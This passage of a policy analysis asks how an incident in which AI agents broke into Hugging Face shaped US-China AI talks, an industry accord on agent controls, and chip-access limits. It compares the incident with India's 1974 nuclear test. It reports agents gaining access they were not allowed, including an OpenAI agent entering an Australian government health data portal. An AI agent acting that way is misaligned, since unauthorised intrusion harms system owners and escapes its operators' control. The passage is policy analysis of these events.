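India's 1974 test is the better comparison because, by Kratzer's account, it mainly helped conclude talks already under way on export rules. The break-in also came during existing efforts. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, dates the agreement to hold new AI talks to the Beijing summit in May, two months before the break-in. Miotti attributes the American executive order to alarm at the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

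The break-in seems to have influenced what these efforts covered. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two governments had discussed a way to communicate about uncontrolled agents and about cyberattacks by groups outside government. Triolo thinks an agent getting into websites without permission is a likely reason for using the new channel. The companies that signed the accord have promised controls to keep models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the break-in quite closely. Other incidents may have contributed, since an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health data portal. Records of officials' private discussions are not available.

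The nuclear exporters applied their new rules through national law, but no comparable rule followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The strictest new measure limits Chinese companies' remote access to chips, although the agents that broke in were American.
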